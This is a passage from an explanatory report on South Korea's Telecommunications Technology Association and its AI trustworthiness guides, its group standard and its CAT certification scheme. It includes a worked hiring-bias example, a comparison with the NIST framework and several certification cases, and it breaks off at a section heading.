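# Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) and its AI trustworthiness guides, standard and certification

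## What is TTA, and how did it come to work on trustworthy AI?

The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA, 한국정보통신기술협회) is South Korea's standards and testing body for information and communications technology (ICT). It adopts technical standards in areas ranging from mobile networks to AI training data, and it tests and certifies products. Since 2021 it has also worked with the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) on the trustworthiness of AI systems, which covers properties such as safety, fairness and explainability. Together they have written guides for developers. TTA has also adopted a standard that builds on those guides, and it runs a voluntary certification scheme called CAT (Certification of AI Trustworthiness). All of this began as voluntary work, but South Korea has also had a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026.

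### The association and its two jobs

TTA's legal basis is Article 34 of the Framework Act on Broadcasting Communications Development (Korea Communications Commission, 2024). In a recruitment notice, TTA (2014) described itself as a public-interest body founded under that article that works on ICT standardisation, testing and certification. The association is older than the Act, which dates from 2010. ETSI (2025), the European telecommunications standards body, traces its partnership with TTA back to 1992, and each may now adopt the other's documents. TTA was also a founding partner in 1998 of 3GPP, the international project that writes mobile phone standards (3GPP, *20th Anniversary Celebrations*, 2018).

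TTA is a membership body, and for a long time only organisations that took part in its programmes could sit on its standards committees. By about 2008 it had opened its lowest-level working groups to anyone interested, mainly to bring in small firms and specialists from other industries. TTA gets some of its money from the state. *TTA Artificial Intelligence Based Technology Project Group Standardization Trends and Strategy*, by TTA staff members Lee and Kim, acknowledges an MSIT grant for research on domestic ICT standards, and MSIT also funds the work on AI trustworthiness.

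Besides writing its own standards, TTA has since April 2016 drafted Korea's national standards (KS) for ICT and acted as the Korean secretariat for the matching international work at ISO and IEC, according to Lee's *Performance Analysis of National Standards(KS) and International Standard Activities*. It also tests products. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind password-free login, lists TTA as an accredited laboratory for security, biometric and document testing on its page *Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA)*. DigitalToday (2026), a Korean technology news site, reports that TTA has also verified commercial drones for the defence ministry and given regulatory support on digital medical products to the food and drug safety ministry. So when the government wanted an organisation to write criteria for AI and check products against them, TTA was already writing standards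 and testing products for other technologies.

### From project group to assembly

By Lee and Kim's count, TTA's standardisation committee had 8 technical committees and 56 project groups in October 2025. The technical committees cover networks, ICT convergence, information security, software and content, broadcasting, radio, intelligent information infrastructure, and mobile communications. Each has project groups for narrower subjects. Min and Kim's *Analysis of Standardization in ICT Convergence* lists 11 under the convergence committee, including groups for intelligent robots, smart health and smart farming.

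A new standard starts as a proposed task. A steering committee decides whether to accept the task and which committee and project group should handle it. In October 2004, the steering committee considered 86 proposed tasks, approved 84 and sent two back for review, including one for a standard telephone keypad, according to minutes printed in TTA's journal (*TTA 표준화위원회 활동소식*, "news from TTA's standardisation committees"). The project group then drafts the text and reports to its technical committee, and the standards assembly votes on the finished draft. In December 2004, the assembly had 254 standards and technical reports on its agenda, according to a later instalment of the same series.

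The assembly can also adopt a revision, withdraw a standard, or recommend one for promotion to a national standard. It did all of these in a written vote in April 2007. According to *표준화/시험인증NEWS* ("standardisation and testing news"), it adopted 18 standards, withdrew an outdated one, and recommended a guideline on making cash machines accessible to disabled people as a candidate national standard. One of the 18 moved Korean mobile phones from a 24-pin charging connector to a 20-pin one. These records are old, and details of the procedure may have changed, but the tiers are the same today and the assembly now meets twice a year.

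TTA has a project group for AI, PG1005, under its committee for intelligent information infrastructure. The group first met in February 2019 and had held 48 meetings by October 2025. Its terms of reference cover basic AI technology (such as terminology and reference architectures), AI models, systems and trustworthiness. By mid-2025 it had produced 19 standards and 9 technical reports, which are information documents and do not count as standards. The early ones dealt with object recognition and question-answering systems, and the trustworthiness standard came in 2023.

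PG1005 does not have the field to itself. Lee and Kim count another 16 AI standards from six other groups:

| Project group | Subject | AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| PG419 | Smart health | 6 |
| PG604 | Software quality evaluation | 5 |
| PG426 | Smart farming and fisheries | 2 |
| PG502 | Personal data protection | 1 |
| PG606 | Metadata | 1 |
| PG607 | Autonomous ships | 1 |

The software quality group has its own standard for evaluating the trustworthiness of AI software. Lee and Kim worry about overlap and contradiction between groups. They also call PG1005's own output fragmented, because more than a third of its standards are data models. They would prefer the standards on each subject to start with requirements, then cover implementation and then tests.

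TTA has since added a group for AI security, PG507. According to DigitalToday's *TTA sets up dedicated project group for AI security standardisation*, the group covers the security of AI systems, including generative and agentic AI, as well as privacy protection and methods for evaluating security. The threats it considers include model theft, adversarial attacks (inputs built to fool a model) and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads.

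### Guides, standards, certificates and laws

Korean news about AI trustworthiness tends to run together several things with quite different force, so it is worth separating them.

A guide is advice. MSIT and TTA publish it, nobody votes on it, and a developer can follow all of it or none.

A group standard (단체표준) is a text that an industry body has formally adopted. A client note from the law firm Shin & Kim, *국내 최초 인공지능 신뢰성 단체표준 제정* (2023) ("Korea's first group standard for AI trustworthiness"), cites the definition in Article 27 of the Industrial Standardization Act, which allows a body recognised by ministerial decree to set standards in a specialised field for public safety, consumer protection or the convenience of its members. Group standards are separate from national and international standards, and they are voluntary. Unlike a guide, a group standard has a number and fixed wording,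 so a contract or test can refer to it unambiguously.

A certificate means that an examiner has checked one particular product against stated criteria and found that it meets them. Its value depends on the criteria and on how thorough the examination was.

A law binds everyone within its scope, and the state can enforce it. A guide or group standard has no legal force unless a law or contract gives it some.

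TTA's standards seem to have a specific, limited value for their users. *Analysis of the Utilization Performance of Domestic ICT Standards and International Standards*, by Choi, Byun and Oh, examined a 2024 survey of users. TTA standards scored well for making research and development more efficient, while international standards did better for reaching foreign markets and for usefulness in certification. All three researchers work at TTA, which makes the findings that favour international standards easier to believe.

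### From ethics principles to checkable criteria

TTA's AI work goes back to the national AI ethics standards, which MSIT and a government policy institute presented to a presidential committee on 23 December 2020, after eight months of work that included a public hearing. The ministry's press release (과기정통부, 2020) sets out "humanity" as the highest value and three principles beneath it: human dignity, the common good of society, and the use of technology for its proper purpose. The ten requirements that follow are human rights, privacy, respect for diversity, prevention of harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency.

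The ministry said explicitly that the standards were not binding. It called them a moral and self-regulatory norm, and said it did not want to hold back research or burden companies unfairly. The standards do not rank their principles, and leave the people affected to discuss any conflicts between them. The wording is correspondingly soft. Under safety, for instance, developers should make an effort to include functions that let users take control when a system makes an obvious error. The ministry knew that this gave developers a goal but no way to tell whether their effort was enough, and it promised checklists.

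That same month, the start-up Scatter Lab released a chatbot called Iruda. Iruda made hateful remarks about sexual minorities, some users drew it into sexual conversations, and there were signs that the company had infringed people's privacy in collecting and using the training data. Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021, about a month after its release.

The government gave Iruda as its first example in its strategy for trustworthy AI, published on 13 May 2021. The document is 관계부처 합동's ("the ministries concerned, jointly") *사람이 중심이 되는 인공지능을 위한 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021), roughly "strategy for realising trustworthy AI for human-centred AI". The ministries noted that Scatter Lab, Iruda's developer, was a specialist AI company with 5 billion won of investment from SoftBank. They cited its case to argue that small firms short of staff and money could not be expected to write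 ethical principles and follow them without help. Pressure also came from abroad. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act the month before, and an international index that ranked South Korea seventh of 194 countries for government AI readiness had placed it only 21st of 34 for responsible use.

The strategy also contains the definition of trustworthiness (신뢰성) that the later work starts from. The ministries describe it as a set of values for dealing with AI's inherent risks and technical limits and for preventing harm as its use spreads. They name five main properties:

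- Safety: the system's judgements do not lead to actions that harm people or the environment.
- Explainability: people can understand the grounds for a result, or at least analyse how it came about when something goes wrong.
- Transparency: users can know about, check and inspect how the system works and what it consists of.
- Robustness: the system keeps its intended performance under outside interference and in extreme conditions.
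- Fairness: the system does not reach conclusions that discriminate against particular groups.

A note lists privacy and sustainability as further candidates. The list has varied, and the 2023 standard has twelve properties. English-language news usually translates 신뢰성 as "reliability", which in engineering has the much narrower meaning that a system keeps working as specified. The Korean word can mean either trustworthiness or reliability, and the 2023 standard uses it both for the overall concept and for one of the twelve properties.

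What the ministries wanted was a chain from principle to product, in three stages. A guidebook would turn principles into technical and ethical requirements for developers. A verification system would then give companies and outside examiners the items and methods for checking whether a product met them. Products that passed could apply for a certificate. The strategy has a worked example for safety. It starts from the OECD's principle of security and safety and arrives at requirements such as setting limits on what data a system may learn from and defining a fallback for when it judges wrongly. The depth of checking was to vary with the risk. In the ministries' illustration a self-driving car faces five safety checks, among them duplicate sources of input data and the ability to avoid danger in situations nobody planned for. A chatbot faces one, which is that it must keep abnormal data out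 of its training. (The example covers safety only. Iruda's failures were mostly of privacy and fairness.)

Certification was to be voluntary and run by industry associations. The ministries' reasons were that the market was young, products varied widely, and companies such as Kakao and Naver were already writing their own principles. The ministries left open the possibility of a government scheme for medicine, transport and other fields where a failure could kill people. They also considered rewards for certified products, such as priority in public purchasing, so a voluntary certificate might eventually become hard for some suppliers to do without.

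The strategy's last page divides up the work. TTA, together with an industry group for AI companies, got the framework for achieving trustworthiness and the voluntary certification. The main steps since then are these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | MSIT announces the national AI ethics standards |
| May 2021 | The government publishes its trustworthy AI strategy |
| 2022 | MSIT and TTA issue three development guides |
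| 2023 | Three more guides follow |
| 6 December 2023 | TTA adopts its trustworthiness requirements as a group standard |
| January 2025 | South Korea enacts the AI Basic Act |
| 22 January 2026 | The Act takes effect |

CAT is the voluntary certificate that the 2021 plan called for. TTA adopted its standard well before the AI legislation passed, but the National Assembly was already considering a bill with provisions to support trustworthiness testing and certification, as Shin & Kim pointed out at the time.

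### TTA in 2026

TTA's Center for Trustworthy AI has handled this work, with one team for policy and another for certification. Both teams still report to TTA, which helps write the guides, adopts the standard and issues the certificates.

AI has become central to TTA's work. At its New Year ceremony in January 2026, the association declared its aim to become the country's specialised institution for AI trustworthiness. DigitalToday reported that it has also replaced its three divisions, for communications, AI and software, with four institutes. The AI Communications Convergence Institute tests technology that combines networks and AI, such as 6G and AI that runs on the device itself. The AX and Software Institute (AX is Korean business shorthand for "AI transformation") helps industries and regions adopt AI. The Information Protection and Safety Institute handles hacking, data leaks, disaster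 safety and blockchain-based identity checks. The AI Foundational Technology Institute tests and certifies the trustworthiness of AI models and services, including agents and robots. It also benchmarks Korean AI chips and measures the performance of data centres.

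## What do the guides and the standard ask a developer to do?

The guides are long lists of questions about how a developer has planned, built and run an AI system. The 2023 general guide has 67 of these questions, called verification items, under 15 requirements. TTA's group standard of December 2023 has the same 15 requirements in a slightly different order. Most of the questions are about whether the developer has done something, and they largely leave open how good the result has to be.

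### Where the questions came from

MSIT and TTA began with a draft, *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* ("guide to developing trustworthy AI"; 과학기술정보통신부·한국정보통신기술협회, 2022). TTA also sent an English version of its early guidebook to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was then drafting its own framework for AI risk. In the English version, TTA justified its detailed list of things to verify by citing the needs of small firms, a justification similar to the one in the 2021 strategy.

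TTA's researchers made that list by collecting technical requirements from international standards, foreign policies and Korean cases, then removing the duplicates. They reviewed the remaining requirements with planners, project leaders, professors and policymakers, according to *Guidelines for Development of Trustworthy AI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. Companies are supposed to use the list to write their own internal rules.

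The edition for hiring tools, 과학기술정보통신부·한국정보통신기술협회's *2024 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서* (2024), describes the underlying scheme most fully. The scheme sorts requirements by the part of the service they concern (data, model, system or user interface), by the stage of the life cycle, and by the property they support. MSIT and TTA chose the properties from the ten requirements of the 2020 ethics standards, taking the four that they thought called for technical measures: respect for diversity, accountability, safety and transparency. For privacy, which is not one of the four, they refer developers to a checklist from the Personal Information Protection Commission. The scheme predates the new national AI ethics principles that 관계부처 합동 issued on 21 August 2026.

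### The 15 requirements

NIST (2024) publishes an English wording of all 67 items, as part of a comparison with its own framework. The requirements fall into five stages:

| Stage | Requirements | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1. Risk management<br>2. AI governance<br>3. Plan for testing trustworthiness | 11 |
| Data | 4. Detailed information about the data<br>5. Checks for abnormal data<br>6. Removal of bias from training data | 19 |
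| Model | 7. Security and compatibility of open-source libraries<br>8. Removal of bias from the model<br>9. Defences against attacks on the model<br>10. Explanation of the model and its results | 12 |
| System | 11. Removal of bias from the implementation<br>12. Safe mode and alerts<br>13. Explanations that users understand | 14 |
| Operation | 14. Traceability and change history<br>15. Explanation of the service's scope and of who or what the user is dealing with | 11 |

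At the planning stage, the developer identifies risks and their likely effects, sets internal rules, and forms a governance group with suitably trained members. The developer also checks whether improving or merging existing, little-used systems would do the job instead. Finally, the developer plans the tests, which may need a simulator, and recruits a panel of users to judge whether the system's explanations make sense.

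Data gets the most attention. The developer records where each dataset came from, trains the people who label it, looks for outliers, and defends against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Ten items deal with bias in the data, covering the recording devices, the choice of features, the labelling rules, the mix of labellers and the sampling method.

At the model stage, the developer checks that open-source libraries are still active and that their licences permit the intended use. The model needs defences against extraction, where someone copies it by querying it repeatedly, and against evasion by adversarial inputs. The developer considers using techniques that explain the model's results if they are applicable, and otherwise finds another way to justify the results to users.

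At the system stage, the developer needs a policy for handling attacks, poor performance and social controversy, and has to consider human intervention where a decision is both uncertain and far-reaching. Six further items concern explanations, including their timing and position on the screen. Once the system is running, the developer keeps logs, tracks changes to the data, tests the model again when new data arrive, and makes sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

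The items vary a lot in difficulty. A company can form a governance group in an afternoon, but building a working defence against model extraction takes serious engineering. A developer can satisfy some items just by trying, such as "Have you made an effort to recruit diverse data labelers?" The 2020 ethics standards had the same weakness, and rewriting a principle as a question doesn't always fix it.

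The list also contains surprisingly little about how well the system does its job. Fourteen items, in requirements 6, 8 and 11, are about removing bias, while accuracy comes up mainly in an item on alerts for poor performance and in the one on retesting after new data. Shin & Kim report that the group standard also leaves out performance evaluation, on the grounds that it is a general software requirement. That is reasonable if somebody else checks performance, but if nobody does, a developer could answer most of the list well and still sell a mediocre product.

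### A worked example: choosing people for interview

A company building a tool that reads job applications and picks people for interview could use requirement 8 of the general guide to address bias in its model. The requirement has one sub-question, "Have you implemented techniques to remove bias in the AI model?", with two verification items. Item 08-1a covers choosing a technique that suits the model. Under item 08-1b, the developer checks whether it has "selected quantitative indicators to evaluate and monitor bias" and is managing them.

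One simple indicator is the difference between two groups' selection rates. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 300 |
| Invited to interview | 120 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% |
| Applicants suitable for the job | 150 | 80 |
| Suitable applicants invited | 105 | 56 |
| Share of suitable applicants invited | 70% | 70% |

The selection rates are 120/400 = 30% for men and 60/300 = 20% for women. The difference is 10 percentage points, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is about 0.67.

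Item 08-1b sets no limit for judging whether that is acceptable, and none of the 67 questions contains a number. The 2024 hiring edition, in which the same item is 09-1b, lists many indicators but no pass mark for any of them. It could have included one, since it mentions the uniform guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under a rule of thumb in those guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The invented tool, at 0.67, would fail that test. A Korean developer may use the rule, but the item does not require it.

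Whether the tool looks biased or fair depends as much on the indicator the developer picks as on the limit. The last row of the table shows a different indicator, equal opportunity, which compares only the applicants who are suitable for the job. On that measure the gap is zero. However, equal opportunity also depends on who decided which applicants were suitable. If past recruiters underrated women, the 80 in the table is too low, and the indicator does not show that bias.

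The hiring edition's list of indicators doesn't help much with this choice. It includes equal opportunity and measures of disparate impact, which are relevant, but also DACOBS, a psychological questionnaire about cognitive biases in people, and cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data. Neither of the last two measures whether a hiring tool treats men and women differently.

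Under this edition, a developer should first analyse the tool's risks, then select the requirements that apply, mark the others "N/A", and answer yes or no to each remaining item. The people responsible look at procedures, code and analysis data, run tests where an item needs them, and may also make a qualitative judgement.

Good evidence for item 08-1b would include a document that names the indicator, the reason for choosing it and the groups it compares. It would also include the code and data behind the calculation, results from before release and from regular intervals since, and a rule about who acts when the gap between groups passes a certain size. A developer with all of this could honestly answer yes even if the gap stayed at 10 points.

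### Editions for particular sectors

In 2023 MSIT and TTA published editions for autonomous driving, medicine and public services. In 2024 they added editions for hiring, smart policing and services that use generative AI. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* counts eight guidebooks from the two years, probably these six and a general edition for each year. No new edition seems to have come out in 2025.

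The hiring edition keeps the 15 requirements but has 69 items instead of 67. Most of the additions are advice specific to hiring. Applicants sit video interviews on their own phones and laptops, so the developer should collect data recorded with many kinds of cameras and microphones, in quiet and noisy rooms. The section on attacks covers applicants who stuff a CV with keywords or copy the phrasing of successful candidates. Explanations have to suit both recruiters and applicants, who want to know different things. Under a new item, 15-2b, the developer checks that users know whether the AI or a person makes the final decision.

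This is more useful to a hiring company than the general wording, though some of the advice is doubtful. A passage on why psychologists should check data labels repeats a claim that fleeting facial expressions reliably reveal deception, and calls machine learning results in this area promising. Psychologists dispute that claim, and even by the passage's own account, trained human observers do little better than chance. The edition has no item on whether the trait a tool measures predicts job performance, which is arguably the first thing to establish about a hiring tool.

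Generative AI has its own edition, probably because parts of the general guide don't suit it. Many of the general guide's data items assume that the developer gathers and labels the training data, but a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model usually can't inspect that data or choose who labels it. The items on bias also fit poorly because they use selection rates, which make much more sense for a tool that sorts people than for one that writes text.

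### The group standard

The group standard is TTAK.KO-10.1497, "Requirements to enhancing trustworthiness for AI systems". It lists twelve characteristics of a trustworthy system: robustness, security, explainability, reliability, safety, predictability, controllability, accountability, transparency, fairness, privacy and resilience. The guides used four broader properties. The hiring edition, for example, includes robustness, security and controllability under safety. The list now includes privacy, but none of the 15 requirements is specifically about privacy.

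The standard also divides the life cycle more finely than the guides do, with eight stages instead of five: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. It identifies six kinds of stakeholder, including the people a system affects.

The standard is voluntary, but it marks all 15 requirements as mandatory, so a developer who claims to follow it must meet all of them. Shin & Kim explain that the drafters had high-risk AI in mind, as defined in the AI bill then before the National Assembly. Requiring all 15 seems sensible for a system that screens patients or job applicants, but it is a lot of work for a low-risk product. It is also a clear change from the guides, which let developers choose what they need.

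TTA aligned the standard with three international documents: ISO/IEC 22989 for terminology, ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on risk management, and ISO/IEC TR 24028 for an overview of trustworthiness in AI. This makes the Korean text easier for foreign engineers to follow, but it doesn't amount to passing an international test, because none of the three documents sets pass-or-fail criteria for products. TR 24028 lists considerations such as transparency and resilience without defining how they relate, according to the hiring edition, so TTA had to work out much of the structure itself.

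The general guide and the standard number their requirements differently. Traceability is requirement 14 in the guide but requirement 4 in the standard, so the guide's requirements 4 to 13 become 5 to 14. Bias in the model, for example, is requirement 8 in the guide and 9 in the standard. The hiring edition uses the standard's numbers, but one of its tables still puts traceability in the operation stage, as the general guide does.

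### What NIST's framework has that the guide lacks

One way to test the general guide's coverage is to compare it with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American framework with 72 subcategories under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In December 2024, TTA staff published a crosswalk, prepared in consultation with NIST, that maps the guide to the framework and the framework to the guide.

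Nearly everything in the guide has a counterpart. Only four of the 67 items have none, and all four are matters of engineering detail:

- plotting the distribution of the training data to spot errors
- collecting data with different kinds of device
- checking whether pre-processing has removed too many features
- looking for bias in the user interface

The fit is worse in the other direction, as 19 of NIST's 72 subcategories have no counterpart in the guide. In several of these, NIST expects an organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, determine whether development or deployment should go ahead, document the risk that remains after its precautions, and have a safe way of retiring the system. The guide's questions are mostly about how to build a system carefully, once the developer has decided to build it.

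The guide also has no counterpart for monitoring the pre-trained models that a developer builds on, documenting test sets and metrics, or checking whether those metrics work. It doesn't cover environmental impact either.

The 53 matched subcategories overstate the overlap, because some of the matches are weak. For instance, NIST's subcategory on privacy risk is paired with two items on protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex or age that should not lead to discrimination. A developer could handle these attributes correctly and still leak applicants' videos. The mismatch is unsurprising, since MSIT and TTA had left privacy to another agency's checklist. The match on safety is also weak. NIST calls for regular evaluation, evidence that the system is safe, and the ability to fail safely, but the crosswalk pairs these with a single item about obtaining a simulator if the system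 needs one.

The crosswalk sometimes understates how much the guide covers, so its counts are only a rough indication. For example, it lists no equivalent for NIST's subcategory on post-deployment monitoring plans, although the guide's items on logs and performance alerts partly cover the same topic.

The hiring edition, published after the general guide but before the crosswalk, narrows the gaps slightly. Its new item 01-1b asks whether any risk makes AI hard to use for the purpose, and the accompanying text tells developers to reconsider using AI if the consequences could be extremely bad. This is close to NIST's decision on whether to proceed, but the item belongs to the planning stage, and no later item repeats the question once test results are available. Item 01-2b asks whether the developer has confirmed that the effects of each risk have shrunk, which the general guide already asked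 as part of a broader item. Unlike NIST's version, neither edition asks the developer to document the remaining risk for customers and users.

The edition also gives an example of rating risks as high, medium or low, in which algorithmic bias is rated high and software bugs low. But its checklist has no item on the level of risk the company is willing to accept, on retiring a system, or on monitoring a pre-trained model. Such monitoring matters most for generative AI services, where the supplier of the underlying model can change the model's behaviour even when the developer changes nothing.

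## How does CAT certification work, and what does a certificate show?

TTA awards CAT certificates to AI products and to organisations for how they manage AI. A certificate has some value because someone other than the seller examines the product. But the public announcements contain no measurements by TTA, so outsiders can't tell from them how often a certified product makes mistakes.

### Who has a certificate

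Press reports and company announcements mention at least five certificates. They give no total, and there may well be more.

| Holder | What TTA certified | Date | Reported version or criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42Maru, a start-up | LLM42, a language model | November 2024 | 11 requirements |
| Muhayu, a language technology company | Monster, an AI interview service | Not given | CAT 1.0 |
| KT, a telecoms company | Mideum K 2.0 Base, a language model | Before July 2026 | Not given |
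| Gyeonggi Province | Its AI governance system | May 2026 | ISO/IEC 38507:2022 |
| KT | Mideum K 2.5 Pro, a language model | July 2026 | CAT 2.0 |

An organisation applies, TTA reviews its product or governance system against TTA's criteria, and TTA grants the CAT mark if the applicant passes. The range of holders suggests that eligibility is broad, but the announcements don't include the eligibility rules, the required documents, the fee, or how long a certificate lasts. It is also unclear whether the examiners or a committee decide the result.

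Other schemes handle these details differently. *Trends of Artificial Intelligence Product Certification Programs* (Shin, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) compares four of them. At the French laboratory LNE, a certification committee decides based on an audit report, and auditors return every year for three years. The World Economic Forum's certificate for facial recognition lasts one year, and applicants must fix any major failing before they get it. In the Korean Standards Association's AI+ scheme, the association audits the company's quality management on site, while a separate testing firm measures properties such as the model's accuracy. Four of the five researchers behind the paper worked on TTA's AI verification team, so TTA knew about these options.

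### The criteria and the two versions

The 42Maru certificate has the clearest link to the development guides. According to The Asia Business Daily's *FortytwoMaru, First in Korea to Obtain AI Reliability Certification*, TTA assessed LLM42 on 11 requirements covering accountability, safety, transparency and respect for diversity. MSIT and TTA organised the guides by the same four properties.

The guides have 15 requirements, though, and the group standard makes all 15 mandatory. One possible explanation is that four of them concern a finished service: bias in the implementation, safe mode and alerts, explanations that users understand, and an explanation of the service's scope. There is little to assess on these points in a language model alone, and leaving them out gives 11. The match may be a coincidence, but if these four were left out, the certificate gives a company that builds a chatbot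 on LLM42 no assurance about them.

Muhayu's announcement has a different list. Venture Square's *Muhayu 'Monster' acquires AI reliability check and certification 1.0* refers to six properties but names nine: safety, security, resilience, explainability, bias and fairness, accountability, transparency, stability and robustness. The Korean version, *무하유 ‘몬스터’, AI 신뢰성 검·인증 1.0 취득*, has the same mismatch, so it isn't a translation error. The nine become six if security is grouped with resilience, accountability with transparency, and stability with robustness. NIST's framework groups its characteristics of trustworthy AI in much the same way, but it has a seventh, privacy, which is missing from both Muhayu's list and the 15 requirements.

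The changes in CAT 2.0 are harder to establish. *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’* (Yun, 2026) describes CAT as covering the governance and trustworthiness of AI adoption and operations. Muhayu described CAT 1.0 as assessing areas such as an AI system's risk management and technology governance. TTA may have widened the scheme from building AI to using it, or KT and Muhayu may just have described it in different words. The governance category could be part of the same revision, since Gyeonggi received the first certificate in it two months before KT's announcement, but the report on Gyeonggi gives no version number.

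For now, a buyer can't tell from the CAT mark alone which criteria a product met. The buyer would need the version, the list of requirements TTA applied, and the reasons for leaving any out.

### Three cases

TTA certified Monster, a Muhayu service that interviews job applicants. Monster analyses their answers, attitude and communication skills in real time, asks follow-up questions, and assesses how well they fit the job and the organisation, to support a human evaluator. The announcement also promotes Prism, a separate Muhayu product that processes more than 1.2 million application essays a year, and reports about 700 corporate customers for the two products combined. These figures are unrelated to TTA's examination.

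Muhayu's chief executive, Shin Dong-ho, said the certificate recognised Monster's explainability and safety. He didn't say it showed that Monster picks better employees, and the guides don't cover that question. The announcement contains no selection rates for men and women or any other groups. An applicant whom Monster rated badly would learn from the certificate that TTA had checked Muhayu's work on fairness, but not how large a gap between groups TTA would accept.

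Gyeonggi's certificate is for an organisation. DigitalToday reports that TTA announced it on 15 May 2026 as the first in the governance category. The governor has final responsibility for AI in the province. A provincial AI committee deliberates and advises, an AI bureau coordinates, and the other departments use AI in their own work. TTA reviewed five areas: decision-making, data use, organisational culture and values, compliance, and risk management.

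The criteria came from ISO/IEC 38507:2022, an international standard on how an organisation's leaders should govern its use of AI. The standard offers guidance and has no pass mark, so TTA must have decided what was enough to pass. This kind of review can cover questions that a product review tends to miss, such as who has the authority to stop a project. But it doesn't certify the systems the province runs. A chatbot that gives residents wrong information about benefits could operate under a certified governance system, although good governance should make it more likely that somebody notices.

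KT's announcement of 8 July 2026 needs the most untangling. TTA awarded CAT 2.0 to Mideum K 2.5 Pro, a closed model with 32 billion parameters that KT sells to businesses for automation, customer service and internal operations. Yun's report contains no account of what TTA tested. It does have benchmark results, which come from elsewhere:

- On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the model beat comparable ones including Alibaba's Qwen-3-30B-A3B and Naver's HyperCLOVA X-32B.
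- On Tau-Square, which measures whether a model can work with other systems to complete tasks, it completed about 87%.

The report treats the Tau-Square result as a pass for accuracy and stability. TTA did not make that finding, and it is a generous reading, because a model that completes 87% of its tasks fails roughly one in eight. Whether that is good enough depends on the task and on whether anyone catches the failures. The benchmarks are evidence separate from the certificate, but they are still useful to a buyer and arguably more informative about performance.

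### Documents or behaviour?

A certificate can rest on evidence about an organization's process or on tests of the system itself. For a bank's chatbot that answers questions about loans, an examiner can check whether the bank has a sensible process by reading its policy on wrong answers, seeing who is responsible for it, and checking the logs. Or the examiner can put several hundred loan questions to the chatbot and count the mistakes, which shows whether the process works, at least on those questions.

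CAT seems to check mainly what the developer did, rather than measure how the system performs. The Asia Business Daily describes it as a check on whether AI models and systems have established governance frameworks, transparency, accountability and the like. Most of the questions in NIST's English list of the guide's 67 items can be answered with records of the developer's work. Some need measurements, such as the item on indicators of bias, and the guides allow for tests, so TTA may well run tests or inspect the applicant's results. But a pass without published figures or thresholds gives outsiders only TTA's overall judgement.

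AI-MASTER, a rival scheme from an industry association and two companies, Suresoft Tech and Selectstar, puts more emphasis on testing than CAT does. Venture Square's *FortiTumaru 'LLM42', AI-MASTER Certification Acquired* reports that the scheme has 63 items, which examiners assess through documents, tests and data, and that more than 60% of the items use automated tools. An automated tool may only scan code or count missing data, so the 60% doesn't measure how much behaviour is tested. LLM42 holds both certificates, though the article dates its CAT certificate to November 2023, a year too early. According to 42Maru, LLM42 scored highly in AI-MASTER on privacy, bias and technical stability, but the announcement doesn't include the scores, so outsiders learn little more from it.

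Selectstar also tests AI services that companies already use. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ “대출 된다”는 AI 오답 잡는다…셀렉트스타의 'AI 안전검사' 현장*, describes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and tests tailored to each service. The errors they look for include an AI wrongly telling a customer that a loan is available. For a company about to put a chatbot in front of customers, this sort of testing is more urgent than CAT certification. But testers find only the failures they think to look for, and a good result doesn't show that anyone will keep monitoring the service, so a careful buyer would want both the testing and the certification.

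### When the model changes

AI products change often, and a certificate describes what TTA examined at one time. Yun reports that KT got a certificate for Mideum K 2.0 Base and later another for Mideum K 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the first didn't carry over to the new model. The article's headline calls KT's model the first in Korea to pass "continuous verification", but the article describes these two separate certifications rather than ongoing monitoring.

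A company can make smaller changes without renaming the product, such as retraining the model on new data, rewriting its standing instructions or replacing the documents it searches. Any of these can alter the product's answers. The announcements don't specify which changes a holder must report or when TTA would look again. The guides recommend that developers track changes and retest after new data arrive, so a company that keeps to its certified process should catch some of the problems itself. Yearly audits like LNE's would reduce the reliance on the company by giving an outsider a chance to check, although a language model can change a lot within a year.

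Until the rules are clearer, it is safest to assume that a certificate covers only the version TTA examined. A customer could ask the company for that version's number, a list of changes made since, and its own test results from before and after each change.

### TTA's other AI services

TTA offers several other checks on AI, and a company may mention any of them in its advertising.

| Service | Known from | Subject |
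|---|---|---|
| AI model security testing | July 2025 | Security from design to operation |
| AX Usability Certification | Early 2026 | Ease of use |
| Manufacturing AX certification | August 2026 | Data, models and AI systems in factories |

The security service began on 1 July 2025. According to MLex's *South Korean technology association begins AI model security-testing service* (2025), TTA tests security requirements at each stage, from model design through data processing and development to operation. The customer gets a report with the results. If the customer shares it, a report can be more useful than a certificate because it can show where a model did badly.

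The usability certificate has little to do with trustworthiness in the sense used here, because an assistant could meet all of its criteria and still be unfair or insecure. The Korea Times' *Hancom’s AI assistant earns TTA’s AX certification* describes 20 criteria, including how easy a product is to learn and how it responds to errors.

The manufacturing certificate is much closer to CAT, but its criteria are more industry-specific. TTA developed it under a regional manufacturing data project of the Ministry of SMEs and Startups, according to *TTA, 제조 특화 AX 인증 서비스 시행* (홍, 2026). It covers the collection and preparation of factory data and the development, deployment and operation of the model. The criteria draw on international standards for data quality, AI quality and testing, and manufacturing systems. These include ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI system testing that ETRI, a Korean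 research institute, took more than five years to establish. Factory AI is easier to test than a general language model because it is usually possible to define a correct result, such as spotting a defective part, and count how often the AI gets it right.

### One organisation in several roles

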